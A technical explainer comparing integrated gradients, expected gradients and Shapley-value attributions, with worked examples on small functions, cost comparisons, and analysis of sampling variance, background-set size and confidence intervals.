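For a product of two features, Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same attributions. Take the input $(3, 1)$ and the baseline $(2, 2)$. At time $t$, $x_1$ equals 3 with probability $t$ and 2 otherwise, so its mean is $2 + t$. Changing $x_2$ from 2 to 1 lowers the product by $x_1$, so the expected contribution of $x_2$ is $-(2+t)$. Integrated gradients integrates the same expression, with $\alpha$ in place of $t$, so the two methods agree at every point on the line from baseline to input as well as in total.

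The same argument works for any multilinear function, meaning one whose graph is a straight line when any one feature varies and the others stay fixed. When features are included independently at random, the mean output of such a function equals its output at the mean input, which is the blend that integrated gradients uses.

### Which models qualify

The two methods also agree on sums of one-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, however the individual functions curve. Feature $i$ contributes $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$ relative to a baseline $x'$, regardless of the other features' values, and both methods average this difference over the baselines. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$ with the baselines 0 and 2, expected gradients gave 7. The marginal Shapley value is also $9 - 2 = 7$, where 2 is the average of $f$ at the two baselines.

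Sun and Sundararajan (2011) prove in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that baseline Shapley and integrated gradients coincide if and only if the function is a multilinear function plus a sum of one-feature functions. The "only if" part requires agreement for every pair of baseline and input, so the two methods can still agree on a particular pair when the model is outside this class.

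Sun and Sundararajan were interested in familiar formulas, such as the one that gives an advertiser's spending as the number of clicks times the average price per click. Formulas like this are multilinear. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) points out that many statistical models are too. Linear regression is multilinear, and it remains so with added products of different features or nonlinear functions of single features, but not with a term like $x_1 x_2^2$.

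Neural networks rarely qualify, because they apply a nonlinear function to weighted sums of many features. Even a single ReLU can make integrated gradients and baseline Shapley disagree widely, as in $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(5,1)$, $x_2$ is always smaller, so the slope for $x_1$ is zero and integrated gradients gives $(0, 1)$. In the Shapley game, changing either feature alone leaves the minimum at 0, so baseline Shapley gives $(0.5, 0.5)$.

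### A gap that more baselines do not close

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$ shows the disagreement in a smooth model. Go from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(1, 1)$, where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 2\alpha \cdot \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac23, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac13 .$$

In the game, the output stays at 0 with either feature alone and rises to 1 with both, so each feature's Shapley value is $\tfrac12$. Both methods' attributions sum to 1, so a completeness check will never detect this kind of difference.

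The gap can also change which feature gets the largest attribution. Adding $0.2\,x_2$ to the function adds 0.2 to the attribution of $x_2$ under both methods. Integrated gradients then gives about $(0.67, 0.53)$ and ranks $x_1$ first, while Shapley gives $(0.5, 0.7)$ and ranks $x_2$ first.

Would averaging over baselines help? Feng and colleagues work out both attributions for a product of one feature with the square of another, for any baseline. Subtracting one from the other for $x_1^2 x_2$ shows that integrated gradients gives $x_1$ more than baseline Shapley does, by

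$$\tfrac16\,(x_1 - x'_1)^2\,(x_2 - x'_2),$$

and gives $x_2$ less by the same amount. The gap between expected gradients and the marginal Shapley value is the mean of this expression over $Q$. If the baselines are spread evenly over the square between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, every baseline inside the square pushes the gap in the same direction. With unlimited draws, expected gradients at $(1,1)$ converges to about $(0.528, 0.306)$, and the marginal Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.333)$.

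Averaging does help when gaps from different baselines have opposite signs. At the input $(1, 0.5)$, half the baselines in the same square have a larger $x_2$ than the input and half have a smaller one, and the gaps cancel exactly. This cancellation depends on where the input lies relative to the data, so it does not help with the unusual inputs that people often most want explained.

### The game that expected gradients does solve

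In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many, infinitely small players. Integrated gradients applies the same calculation to a model. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by dividing each feature's change from baseline to input into $m$ equal steps and treating each step as a player. The ordinary Shapley value then averages each step's contribution over random orderings, such as two steps of $x_1$, one of $x_2$, then another of $x_1$. As $m$ grows, the paths given by these orderings concentrate around the straight line from the baseline to the input, and for a smooth function the result approaches integrated gradients.

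For $x_1^2 x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the total for the steps of $x_1$ works out to $\tfrac23 - \tfrac{1}{6m}$:

| Steps per feature | Total for $x_1$ | Total for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline Shapley) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| limit (integrated gradients) | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Expected gradients averages these limits over the baselines. It exactly solves a game in which all features arrive gradually at the same rate, whereas in the marginal Shapley game each feature arrives in one jump.

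Neither game is obviously the right one for explaining a model. Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, and a model multiplies both copies by a third feature. With a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature $\tfrac13$, so the duplicated measurement gets $\tfrac23$. If the two copies are merged into one feature, the model becomes $x_1^2 x_2$. Integrated gradients still gives the measurement $\tfrac23$, but its Shapley value drops to $\tfrac12$. Expected gradients has the same advantage as integrated gradients, because the attribution of a group of features is always the sum of its members' attributions.

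Shapley values suit features that can only be 0 or 1 better than expected gradients do. On such inputs, $x_1^2 x_2$ and $x_1 x_2$ always give the same output, and they have the same Shapley values when the baselines are also made of zeros and ones. Their expected gradients differ because the method uses slopes at values like 0.4, which no real case can have and where the network's behaviour is a side effect of training.

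Sundararajan and Najmi compare baseline Shapley and integrated gradients by the conditions that uniquely determine each method. Apart from minor technicalities, both satisfy the same four conditions, and each is the only method that satisfies those four plus a fifth condition of its own. For baseline Shapley, the fifth condition is that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. Integrated gradients can violate this condition. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline, it gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0.5 at $(0.5, 1)$ but 0 at $(2, 1)$.

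The extra condition for integrated gradients is proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the 5 to 1 split slightly more principled. But proportionality is of little use when averaging over baselines, because the proportions change with the baseline. Expected gradients therefore loses the property that distinguishes integrated gradients. Monotonicity, the condition that distinguishes baseline Shapley, still holds after averaging, so marginal Shapley values keep it.

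### Does expected gradients approximate SHAP values?

The SHAP documentation describes integrated gradients values as "a bit different from SHAP values". It presents expected gradients as an adaptation that approximates SHAP values by rewriting the integral as an expectation and sampling the reference inputs from a background set.

Rewriting the integral doesn't change the attributions. Sampling the references gives them the same total as marginal Shapley values, but how that total is divided among the features still depends on the straight line. The claim therefore holds only under further assumptions:

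- The model is close to a multilinear function plus one-feature functions across the whole region that the baselines and the input span, or the gaps happen to cancel.
- Both calculations use the same baselines, drawn as complete rows. If someone computes Shapley values by drawing each feature's baseline value separately, the running example gains the baselines $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$, and its Shapley values become $(2, 0)$ instead of $(1.5, -0.5)$.
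- "SHAP values" means marginal Shapley values. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee originally defined SHAP through conditional expectations, and Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the marginal and conditional versions coincide if the features are independent.
- The number of draws is large enough for the estimate to settle.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) gives a shorter list of assumptions for `GradientShap`, Captum's version of the method. It lists independent features and a model that behaves almost linearly between the baseline and the input. Neither is necessary for matching marginal Shapley values. In the running example, the match is exact even though the two features are perfectly correlated across the baselines and the model is a product. Linear behaviour along the path isn't sufficient either. The output of $\min(x_1,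 x_2)$ rises linearly along the path from $(0,0)$ to $(5,1)$, but with $(0,0)$ as the only baseline, expected gradients gives $(0, 1)$ and the Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5)$. They differ because the Shapley game also evaluates the model at $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are not on that path.

### What each method costs

Computing marginal Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ features, with every baseline. For more than about 20 features, people generally use sampling instead.

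The usual approach is to sample feature orders. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes a simple version that draws a random order and a random baseline and builds two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. Features before it in the order come from the explained input, and those after it come from the baseline. The difference between the two outputs is one sample of the feature's contribution, which takes two model calls. Going through the whole order and switching features from baseline to input one at a time takes only about one call per feature, because each output is used for two neighbouring features.

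*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) uses Owen's formula instead. It switches on each of the other features with probability $t$ and measures what the feature of interest adds. Among the Shapley samplers, this one is the most similar to expected gradients. For a multilinear model, one gradient at the blended point gives every feature's exact average contribution over those random switches. In the running example, a draw with the baseline $(2,2)$ and $\alpha = 0.25$ gave $(1.75, -2.25)$, which are exactly the expected contributions at $t = 0.25$.

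The health data in the original work on expected gradients has 118 features after encoding. For one prediction, the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Cost of one draw | Cost of 200 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 1 gradient call | 200 gradient calls |
| Sampled orders, reusing outputs | about 118 model calls | about 23,600 model calls |
| Sampled orders, one feature at a time | 236 model calls | 47,200 model calls |

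Computing a gradient takes a small multiple of the compute needed for a plain model call. For an image of 10,000 pixels, 200 sampled orders need about two million model calls, while expected gradients needs 200 gradients. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since 200 draws don't give both methods the same accuracy. Some Shapley samplers also need fewer model calls. KernelSHAP fits a weighted regression to the model's outputs for many random groups of features, so it uses each output to estimate the values for all features. Without further assumptions, it still needs at least about as many groups as there are features.

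People who compute Shapley values for images usually treat patches of pixels as single features to reduce the number of players. This changes the game, as the example of the duplicated measurement shows, so a patch's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its pixels' individual Shapley values.

### Baselines built from coalitions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, try to get closer to Shapley values while still using gradients. Their method, Shapley Integrated Gradients, creates each baseline by copying a random group of features from the explained input into a fixed reference input. It then averages the integrated gradients over many such baselines. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, list it next to expected gradients as a remedy for the arbitrary baseline, but expected gradients takes its baselines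 from other examples, whereas Shapley Integrated Gradients makes them from the example it explains.

For $x_1^2 x_2$, Shapley Integrated Gradients with the group weights Liu, Chen and colleagues propose gives $(0.583, 0.417)$, which halves the gap between integrated gradients and the Shapley values. But the method can also introduce an error where plain integrated gradients has none. The function $x_1 + x_1 x_2$ is multilinear, so plain integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives the exact Shapley values, $(1.5, 0.5)$, while Shapley Integrated Gradients gives $(1.25, 0.5)$. The sum is too small because any feature copied from the input gets zero attribution in that round. Liu, Chen and colleagues say they want only the relative sizes, but the ratio is also wrong, at 2.5 instead of 3.

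The method also has a problem in how it draws its groups. The Shapley value gives each group size the same total weight, and so does the paper's proof. The printed algorithm instead chooses a size in proportion to the weight of a single group of that size. With 12 players, about 89% of its baselines would then contain either none of the input's features or all but one.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the method on small grid-world tasks with 12 and 20 players, where they could compute the true Shapley values. Over ten runs, it ranked the players closer to their true order than a zero, mean or random baseline did. On 500 photographs, removing the pixels it ranked highest had about the same effect as removing those ranked highest using a zero or mean baseline. They did not compare the method with expected gradients.

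### Measured gaps

Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, built a benchmark that could be used to measure directly how closely expected gradients matches Shapley values. They generated five synthetic datasets of movement-like sequences from distributions they chose, which let them compute reference Shapley values for trained classifiers. With up to 12 players, they evaluated every group of players, so those values contain no sampling error. They graded ten attribution methods by their distance from the reference, but all ten hide parts of the input and rerun the model, and none uses gradients.

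Adding expected gradients to such a benchmark would take care, because Papillon and colleagues fill the hidden features with their mean and run the model once, instead of averaging the outputs over many fillings. In the running example, their game would give Shapley values of $(2, 0)$. Expected gradients gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ and would appear to be wrong, although it matches the marginal Shapley values exactly. They also found that how they grouped the features into players (by body joint, time window or both) affected the quality of the explanations more than what they put in place of the hidden features. Expected gradients avoids that choice, since a user can compute the attributions once and add them up in any grouping.

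Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo measured the gap between integrated gradients and baseline Shapley for a single baseline. They simulated 10,000 cases from a known formula, trained ReLU networks on them, and computed attributions for 100 random points, using the centre of the data as the baseline. Their first formula was a sum of five one-feature functions. The two methods agree exactly on this formula, so any gap had to come from the network's error in approximating it, and the gaps were small. The second formula had eight features and included terms on which the methods disagree, such as $0.5\,x_3 x_4^2$ and $2\max(x_5, x_6)$. The gaps were larger here, but not much larger for the network than for the formula itself.

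Feng and colleagues conclude that the differences are modest and that the choice can be made on convenience. They favour baseline Shapley because it also works for decision trees, which have no useful gradients. Their evidence that the differences are modest is thin. They show the gaps only as histograms, so it isn't clear how often the two methods ranked the features differently, and we can infer little about image models with many thousands of inputs from networks with eight. Averaging over baselines could shrink the gaps or leave them as they are, depending on the data.

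For a small network, users can measure the difference between expected gradients and the exact marginal Shapley values for a given prediction. With ten features and a background set of 100 rows, the exact values take $1{,}024 \times 100 = 102{,}400$ model calls, which is practical. Expected gradients should be run with many samples so that sampling error adds little to the difference.

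## How many samples are needed and where the variance comes from

The number of draws that expected gradients needs depends on how much single draws vary, which can differ widely between the features of one prediction. In the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at $(3, 1)$ with equally likely baselines $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$, $x_2$ needs more than ten times as many draws as $x_1$ to reach the same precision.

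### Two sources of variance

For feature $i$, a draw of the baseline $x'$ and the position $\alpha$ gives the result

$$g_i(x', \alpha) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

If the baseline stays fixed and only $\alpha$ varies, the results scatter around the integrated gradients attribution from that baseline. The variance of this scatter, averaged over baselines, is the within-path variance $W$. The attributions also differ from one baseline to the next, and their variance is the between-baseline variance $B$:

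$$B = \mathrm{Var}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big], \qquad W = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\alpha}\, g_i(x', \alpha)\big].$$

By the law of total variance, a single draw has variance $B + W$.

In the running example, both parts are easy to work out. A uniform $\alpha$ has variance $1/12$, so $3\alpha$ has variance $9/12 = 0.75$.

| Baseline | Draw for $x_1$ | Mean | Variance | Draw for $x_2$ | Mean | Variance |
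|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $3\alpha$ | 1.5 | 0.750 | $3\alpha$ | 1.5 | 0.750 |
| (2, 2) | $2 - \alpha$ | 1.5 | 0.083 | $-(2 + \alpha)$ | −2.5 | 0.083 |

Averaging the variances over the two baselines gives $W = 0.417$ for both features. The means for $x_1$ are equal, so its $B$ is 0. The means for $x_2$ lie 2 above and 2 below their average of $-0.5$, so its $B$ is 4.

The average of $n$ independent draws has variance $(B + W)/n$, and its standard error is the square root of that, so halving the standard error takes four times as many draws. With 200 draws, the standard error is 0.046 for $x_1$ and 0.149 for $x_2$. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 167 draws for $x_1$ ($0.417/0.05^2$) and about 1,767 for $x_2$ ($4.417/0.05^2$).

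$x_2$ needs extra draws entirely because of $B$, which measures how strongly the attribution depends on the baseline. So the features for which a single baseline would be most misleading also need the most sampling.

### Dividing a fixed number of gradient calls

A user could also take several points on each path, as people do when they compute integrated gradients. Suppose there are $K$ random baselines with $M$ random points on each path. For a given baseline, averaging $M$ points cuts the within-path variance to a fraction $1/M$, but leaves the differences between baselines untouched. Averaging over $K$ baselines then divides everything by $K$:

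$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{B}{K} + \frac{W}{KM}.$$

The cost is $N = KM$ gradient calls. Written in terms of $N$, the variance is $(MB + W)/N$. Raising $M$ therefore only increases the first term, and $M = 1$ is best for any feature with $B > 0$. When $B = 0$, the division makes no difference. For 200 gradient calls in the running example:

| Baselines | Points per path | Standard error for $x_1$ | Standard error for $x_2$ |
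|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.046 | 0.149 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.046 | 0.287 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.046 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.046 | 1.001 |

The last row comes from running ordinary integrated gradients with 50 points from four random baselines and averaging the results. The standard error for $x_2$ is then twice the size of the attribution.

The error in that estimate is also easy to underestimate, because treating the 200 results as independent typically gives a standard error of about 0.13, when the real one is 1. The correct calculation first averages the points on each path and then uses the spread of the four averages. Even this fails in one run out of eight, when all four baselines happen to be the same and the spread is close to zero.

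Using more points per path can help if baselines take a lot of compute to produce, for example if a generative model has to produce each one. If a baseline takes as much compute as $c$ gradient calls, the best number of points per path is about $\sqrt{cW/B}$. For $x_2$ this is still only 1 when $c = 10$, and about 3 when $c = 100$.

These formulas assume random points. Most code for integrated gradients puts the points on an evenly spaced grid, which replaces the random error along the path with a fixed error. In the running example, the slopes change linearly along each path, so the midpoint $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the exact attribution for each baseline. Using it in every draw would remove $W$, leaving $x_1$ with no error and $x_2$ with a standard error of 0.141.

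A coarse grid introduces a bias when the function is curved along the path. For $f(x) = x^3$ between 0 and 1, the correct attribution is 1, but the midpoint alone gives 0.75 and a grid of two midpoints gives 0.94. Averaging over more baselines doesn't remove this error. Increasing $M$, the number of points per path, reduces it but leaves fewer baselines for the same number of gradient evaluations. Shifting the grid by a random amount for each baseline removes the bias. With one point per path, this is the same as drawing $\alpha$ uniformly, as the original algorithm does.

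### The error from a small background set

So far the baselines have come directly from $Q$. In practice they come from a background set, and Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, notes that people commonly use the full training sample, a random subsample or cluster centres, often because it is convenient. A random subsample adds an error of its own. With $R$ rows drawn at random from $Q$ and $n$ draws from those rows, the total variance is approximately

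$$\frac{B}{R} + \frac{B + W}{n}.$$

The first term is the error from having only $R$ rows, and the second is the error from sampling them. Increasing $n$ shrinks only the second.

For example, a random background set of 100 rows might contain 55 copies of $(0,0)$ and 45 of $(2,2)$. Expected gradients for $x_2$ would then converge to $0.55 \times 1.5 - 0.45 \times 2.5 = -0.3$, however many draws the user makes. The value for $Q$ is $-0.5$. This difference of 0.2 is typical for 100 rows, since the standard error is $\sqrt{4/100} = 0.2$.

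| Rows in the background set | Draws | Error from the set | Error from drawing | Combined standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.249 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.200 | 0.015 | 0.201 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.020 | 0.149 | 0.150 |

Using a hundred times more rows helps more here than taking a hundred times more draws. Extra rows only require more memory, so there is little reason to cut a training set down to 100 rows if the full set fits.

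Repeating the explanation with the same background set doesn't reveal the first error, because every run shares it. It isn't an error if the user wants a comparison with those particular rows, such as 100 patients from a control group.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured how the size of the background set affects SHAP values. They trained a small neural network to predict death in hospital from 21 variables, using records of 44,918 intensive care admissions. They then explained its predictions with SHAP's `DeepExplainer`, which also averages over a background set. For each size between 100 and 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random background sets and recomputed the SHAP values of the 13,476 held-out admissions.

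The variance fell roughly as $B/R$ predicts. Going from 100 to 1,000 rows should cut it to a tenth. For age, the sum of the variances over the admissions fell from 153.31 to 11.21, a factor of about 14. Across the 21 variables, the factor ranged from 5 to 23, with a median of 13. Divided over all 13,476 admissions, the sums for age correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.11 with 100 rows and 0.03 with 1,000. Those are large fluctuations for a model whose output is a probability, and Yuan and colleagues point out that the SHAP documentation suggests 100 random rows as adequate. Their figures may be too low, because they computed the variance of the absolute SHAP values, so a value that switched between $0.1$ and $-0.1$ would have zero variance.

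Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their total absolute SHAP value over all admissions. Summing over thousands of admissions doesn't average away the error, because every admission uses the same background set. They divided each ranking into quarters and scored how well neighbouring variables kept their order from one background set to another, with 1 for a perfect match. The score rose from 0.432 with 100 background rows to 0.644 with 1,000. A looser score, based only on whether the same variables fell in the same quarter, rose from 0.868 to 0.924. So a user could trust which variables were near the top, but not their exact order. The middle of the ranking was less stable than either end.

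The study used one dataset and one model, so its numbers may not apply elsewhere. The advice to use as many rows as possible doesn't depend on them, because it follows from the $1/R$ rule. But the running time of `DeepExplainer` grows in proportion to the number of rows, so Yuan and colleagues suggest timing a run with 100 rows first.

If memory or compute limits the number of rows, choosing them carefully helps. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) replaced random selection with kernel thinning, an algorithm that picks a small subset of rows over which smooth functions have nearly the same averages as over the full dataset. Cutting 25,000 to 50,000 rows down to 128 took about 5 to 10 seconds on an ordinary processor.

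Researchers tested kernel thinning with expected gradients on neural networks for 18 datasets, choosing $\sqrt{n}$ rows from a dataset of $n$ and repeating each experiment 33 times. They measured error against attributions computed with the full validation set or, for large datasets, with a sample 20 times the size of the chosen subset. Compared with choosing rows at random, kernel thinning reduced the mean absolute error by 35% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 40% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 21% on CIFAR-10.

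Baniecki and colleagues say that this reduces the number of rows needed by a factor of two to three. If the error of random selection falls as $1/\sqrt{R}$, error reductions of 35% and 40% correspond to using 2.4 and 2.8 times as many random rows, but a reduction of 21% corresponds to only 1.6 times as many. Their theoretical bound applies to a model's average output when some features come from the background set. Expected gradients uses slopes instead, so the support for using kernel thinning with it is experimental.

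Clustering is a more familiar way to shorten a background set, and Yuan and colleagues mention it as an option. Baniecki and colleagues found that it often led to larger errors in their experiments. One likely reason is that cluster centres lose the proportions of the data if they are weighted equally. Suppose 90% of the rows are near $(0,0)$ and 10% near $(2,2)$. The correct attribution for $x_2$ is about $0.9 \times 1.5 - 0.1 \times 2.5 = 1.1$, but two equally weighted centres would give $-0.5$.

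### Where the figure of 200 draws comes from

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* tests how many draws the attributions need to converge. Erion and colleagues used a synthetic dataset with 1,000 rows and 60 features, some of them in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99, and a target that was a linear function of the features. They explained all 1,000 rows with the full dataset as the background, then measured the mean absolute difference between those attributions and the ones from fewer draws. They judged the attributions "well-converged" by 100 to 200 draws and used 200, which is also SHAP's default, in the rest of their benchmarks.

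A rough calculation shows what "well-converged" means here. If the model has learned the linear function, a draw for feature $i$ gives $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's coefficient. This doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so $W = 0$. The features have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1, so $B$ is about $w_i^2$. With $n$ draws, the average error is then about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the average size of an attribution, or 10% for 100 draws and 7% for 200.

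That may be good enough for comparing attribution methods on a benchmark, but it doesn't generalize to other models. A network with strong interactions can have a much larger $B$ relative to its attributions, and a curved one also has a nonzero $W$. In the running example, 200 draws give a standard error of 3% of the attribution for $x_1$ and 30% for $x_2$. An average over 60 features and 1,000 rows would also hide a few features that converge slowly. Since the dataset was also the background set, the check couldn't detect error from using too few background rows.

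### Getting more from each draw

The simplest improvement is to draw baselines without replacement. The standard algorithm can pick the same row twice while it misses others. If all $n$ draws use different rows of a background set of $R$ rows, the between-baseline part of the variance becomes

$$\frac{B}{n} \cdot \frac{R - n}{R - 1}.$$

Drawing 200 baselines from 1,000 rows without replacement makes the variance from the choice of baselines 20% lower than drawing with replacement. With 1,000 draws, it is zero because every row appears exactly once. A user with 100 rows and 200 draws can get the same benefit by using each row twice. The sampling variance is then just $W/n$, but the error from having only 100 rows is unchanged.

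Spreading out the values of $\alpha$ reduces $W$. Stratified sampling does this by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into $n$ equal slices, taking one random point from each, and assigning the points to the baselines in random order. This removes the variation along the path that all baselines share. In the running example, that shared part accounts for only 0.083 of the 0.417, because the results rise with $\alpha$ on one path and fall on the other. Stratified sampling works much better when each row appears many times and has its own set of slices.

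A control variate reduces $B$. The idea is to subtract from each draw a quantity that varies in a similar way and whose mean is known exactly, and then to add the mean back. A linear approximation to the model supplies a suitable quantity, with the slope taken at the explained input:

$$h_i(x') = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

Its mean $\bar h_i$ follows directly from the mean of feature $i$ over the background set. Each draw then contributes

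$$g_i(x', \alpha) - c\,\big(h_i(x') - \bar h_i\big).$$

The correction averages to zero, so any fixed coefficient $c$ leaves the expected result unchanged. But a poor choice of $c$ can increase the variance. The slopes at $(3,1)$ are 1 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$:

| Feature | IG from the two baselines | $h_i$ from the two baselines | $B$ with $c = 0$ | $B$ with $c = 1$ | Best $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
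| $x_1$ | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1.5 and −2.5 | 3 and −3 | 4 | 1 | 2/3 |

With $c = 1$, the control variate cuts $B$ from 4 to 1 for $x_2$ but raises it from 0 to 1 for $x_1$. Each feature therefore needs its own fitted coefficient, equal to the covariance of the draws with $h_i$ divided by the variance of $h_i$. The fitted coefficients here bring $B$ to zero for both features, but only because a line can always pass through two points. With real data, a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of $B$ remains, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $h_i$ and the integrated gradients attribution across baselines.

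Fitting $c$ on a separate set of pilot draws keeps the estimate unbiased. If the slope at the input is zero, as it often is in a saturated network, $h_i$ is also zero and the correction does nothing. Regressing the draws on the baseline value $x'_i$ avoids this problem, and gives the same result as a fitted $c$ when the slope is nonzero.

A control variate can also correct part of the error from a small background set, if the user computes $\bar h_i$ from the whole training set. In the background set with 55 copies of $(0,0)$ and 45 of $(2,2)$, the mean of $x_2$ is 0.9 instead of 1, so $h_2$ averages 0.3 instead of 0. With $c = 2/3$, the correction subtracts 0.2 and moves the attribution from $-0.3$ back to $-0.5$. The correction is again exact only because there are just two distinct baselines.

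With 200 gradient calls, these changes have the following effects on the running example:

| Method | Standard error for $x_1$ | Standard error for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.046 | 0.149 |
| Stratified $\alpha$, independent baselines | 0.041 | 0.147 |
| Control variate with $c = 1$ | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Control variate with fitted $c$ | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Each baseline 100 times, random $\alpha$ | 0.046 | 0.046 |
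| Each baseline 100 times, stratified $\alpha$ | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The last two rows flatter the methods, because few background sets are so small that each row can appear 100 times.

### What a completeness check can detect

Expected gradients has a completeness check like the one for integrated gradients. It compares the sum of the attributions with $f(x)$ minus the mean output over the background set. For integrated gradients, the online textbook *Deep Model Explainability* tolerates a gap of a few percent. For expected gradients, the gap comes from both the random choice of points on the paths and the random choice of baselines.

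If each path has enough points for the first cause to vanish, the gap equals the mean output over the background set minus the mean output over the baselines actually drawn. Suppose four baseline draws in the running example give $(0,0)$ three times and $(2,2)$ once. The estimate is $(1.5, 0.5)$, which sums to 2 instead of 1. The gap correctly indicates an error, and here the attribution to $x_2$ has the wrong sign.

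If the two equally likely baselines are now $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$, integrated gradients gives $(4.5, -1.5)$ from the first and $(0.5, 2.5)$ from the second, so expected gradients is $(2.5, 0.5)$. If three of the four draws are $(0,2)$, the estimate is $(3.5, -0.5)$. Again $x_2$ has the wrong sign, but the estimate has the correct sum, 3. The model outputs 0 at both baselines, so the errors in the two features always cancel. Adding more points to each path, the usual remedy for a gap, would close it but leave these errors in place.

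A large gap therefore proves that the attributions contain errors, but a small one is only weak evidence that each feature's attribution is accurate. The gap is more useful for finding bugs in code. Summing each draw's results over all features gives one total per draw, and the spread of these totals gives a standard error for their mean. A gap of many standard errors suggests a bug, such as taking the gradient of one output and comparing the sum of the attributions with a different output.

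### Confidence intervals and stopping rules

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, criticise Shapley-based methods for using small samples of baselines, which they call reference inputs, without quantifying the uncertainty in the results. They address this with the ordinary confidence interval for a mean, which applies because marginal Shapley values are averages over baselines, so a random sample of baselines gives a random sample of attributions.

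The same reasoning works for expected gradients, because it is also a mean over baselines. With one point per path, an approximate 95% interval for feature $i$ is

$$\bar g_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar g_i$ is the average of the $n$ draws and $s_i$ is their standard deviation. In the running example, 200 draws give intervals with a half-width of about 0.09 for $x_1$ and 0.29 for $x_2$. The formula needs only a running sum of squares for each feature, which takes no extra gradient calls. It assumes independent draws, so it would overstate the error of draws without replacement or with stratified $\alpha$. For those, a user can repeat the whole procedure several times and use the spread of the results.

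The interval covers the error from sampling baselines from the background set. It also covers the error from using that set to represent $Q$ only if each baseline is a fresh draw from $Q$.

Merrick and Taly also point out that averaging the separate attributions loses information. For $x_2$, more draws shrink the standard error, but the standard deviation stays at about 2.1. A standard deviation this large beside an average of $-0.5$ suggests that the average may combine large positive and negative values. To find out how much of this spread comes from the baselines, a user can do a short trial run with two random points on each path. Half the mean squared difference between the two results estimates $W$, and subtracting it from the variance of single draws gives $B$.

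Ranking two features depends on the difference between their attributions. Both attributions use the same draws, so their errors are usually correlated, and it is safest to compute the difference within each draw and then the standard error of the mean difference. For $x_1$ minus $x_2$ in the running example, every draw from $(0,0)$ gives 0 and every draw from $(2,2)$ gives 4, whatever $\alpha$ is. With 200 draws, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.141.

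With many features, some confidence intervals will miss the correct value by chance. For the 118 features in the health data of Erion and colleagues, about six of the 95% intervals would miss on average. Widening each interval from 1.96 to about 3.5 standard errors on either side of the estimate gives roughly a 95% chance that all 118 contain the correct values.

To reach a desired standard error $\varepsilon$, a user can estimate $s_i^2$ from a pilot run of perhaps 100 draws, then use about $s_i^2/\varepsilon^2$ draws in the full run. Each gradient call covers all features, so the largest variance among the features that matter determines $n$. Checking the standard error after every draw and stopping as soon as it is small enough is riskier. In the running example, the first five draws all use the same baseline in one run out of 16, and the estimated standard error for $x_2$ is then far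 too low.

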